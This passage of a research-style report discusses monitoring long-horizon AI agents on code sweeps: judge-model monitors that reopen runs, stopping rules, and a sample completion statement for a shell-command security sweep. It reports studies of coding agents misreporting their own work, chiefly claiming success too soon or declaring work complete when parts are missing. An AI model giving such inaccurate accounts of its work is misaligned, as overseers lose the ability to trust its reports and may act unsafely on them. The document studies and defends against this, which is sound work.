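A check can prevent an early stop only if it can act after the agent has finished. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, point out that a prompt can't restart an agent that has stopped. They built a monitor that starts the agent, waits until its result files are complete, sends a summary to a judge model, and can reopen the run. Their agent was trying to improve the wildfire formula in a model of the world's ecosystems. In one run, the monitor rejected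 a state that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped, though the run still ended with the original formula. In another, the monitor blocked the agent from stopping at an improvement too small to distinguish from noise. These are single runs with no measured average effect, and the judge was the same model as the agent, so it may have missed some of the same problems.

### How much of this applies to a sweep

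None of the five experiments tested a sweep, and four used bounded tasks. The questions had answers, the bug fixes had tests, and Liu's tasks had a trusted list of required answers. The wildfire task was open-ended, but its goal was to find the best formula rather than every instance of something.

The coverage checks should carry over well to sweeps, because a ledger provides the list that Liu's system and HALT depend on. But a certificate would cover only the items on that list.

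Agents would probably also apply a sweep's stopping rule unreliably. The rule for the shell-command sweep depends on a count across 14 or more sessions, and an agent that starts fresh in each session can't keep that count. The evidence comes mostly from small open models, so a stronger model might follow a written rule better. The team would still have little reason to rely on that when a few lines of code can do the counting.

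Enforcing a badly chosen rule doesn't improve it. The saving from stopping after two passing tests also won't carry over to audits and sweeps, because a passing test is much more direct evidence that the work is done than a search that finds nothing.

### What agents' reports get wrong

When the search ends, the agent often reports the result itself. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too soon.

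False reports made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems of all kinds became less frequent. The growth was not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools alone, so some of it may reflect the shift towards command-line agents, where false reports made up a larger share. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91% needed an objection from the developer, and agents corrected themselves unprompted in only 3%. These figures leave out errors that developers never noticed.

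Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting and in which the agent admitted the error. Of 339 false or unsupported claims, 69.3% overstated success. The most common type, with 110 claims, was saying that work was complete when a required part was missing. In one example, an agent replaced a text field with a dropdown in one form, ran a successful build and reported "All changes are in place." This was in effect a very small sweep, and the agent missed two instances on the same page, where the separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text fields.

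Those percentages describe errors that users caught and agents admitted, so they may not represent false claims in general. In a separate random sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

The researchers also built a detector that compares a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. Asking the same model whether the report contained unfaithful claims caught 60%. A team could run such a check before accepting a report, but the check can't reveal an instance that the search missed, because the record doesn't contain it.

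A report's verdict can also be right when its facts are wrong. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, asked models to interpret the results of software checks. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated facts and another 11 claimed more than the results covered. The harness should therefore fill in the numbers in a sweep's report from its own records and leave the agent to describe the individual findings.

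### A closing statement

Yang, He and colleagues suggest that a claim of completion should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified. They have not tested whether such reports lead readers to better decisions. A sweep also needs to report its stopping rule and an estimate of what it missed. For the shell-command sweep, the statement might contain:

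| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope and version | All 300 source files at commit `4f2a9c1`. An instance is a call that passes user input to a shell. The scope excludes third-party packages. |
| Places examined | The agents examined 294 files. They could not open the other six, which are compiled templates. |
| Stopping rule | At least 14 passes, ending with two in a row that add no confirmed instance, and a cap of 40. The team set the rule on 2 November, before the first pass, and did not change it. |
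| Why the search ended | Pass 14 added one confirmed instance. Passes 15 and 16 finished normally and added none. |
| Findings | 29 distinct findings. A security engineer confirmed 17, rejected 10 and could not settle 2. |
| Estimated remainder | Two or three more instances that this set-up would eventually report, with a 95% range of 0 to 18. |
| Random check | The engineer read 60 of the 287 files with no confirmed instance and found nothing. With 95% confidence, at most 12 of the 287 contain an instance. |
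| What the search can't see | Input that arrives through another company service, and commands built inside third-party packages. |
| What it could easily miss | An instance that only one pass in 20 reports had a 44% chance of escaping all 16 passes. |

The estimated remainder comes from the overlap between passes. Four confirmed instances appeared in exactly one pass and three in exactly two, so the Chao2 estimate is (15/16) × 4² / (2 × 3) = 2.5. With so few instances, the range around this estimate is wide. The statement should include the range, because "two or three" alone sounds far more certain than it is. The random check also covers instances that this set-up could never report, provided the engineer would recognise them.

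The date of the rule matters because a team that chooses its rule after seeing the results can always find one that the search has already met. If the team changes the rule partway through, the statement should include both versions and the reason for the change. If the search ended because it hit its cap or ran out of money, the statement should include that too.

Without prompting, an agent is likely to write "All instances found" instead. That would be false, because this application contains 20 instances and three are still there, but a reader couldn't tell from the sentence. A manager who believed it might switch off the filter that blocks suspicious input. With the longer statement, the manager has a reason to keep the filter on, and the next team knows to start with the six unopened templates, the two unsettled findings and the input that arrives from other services.
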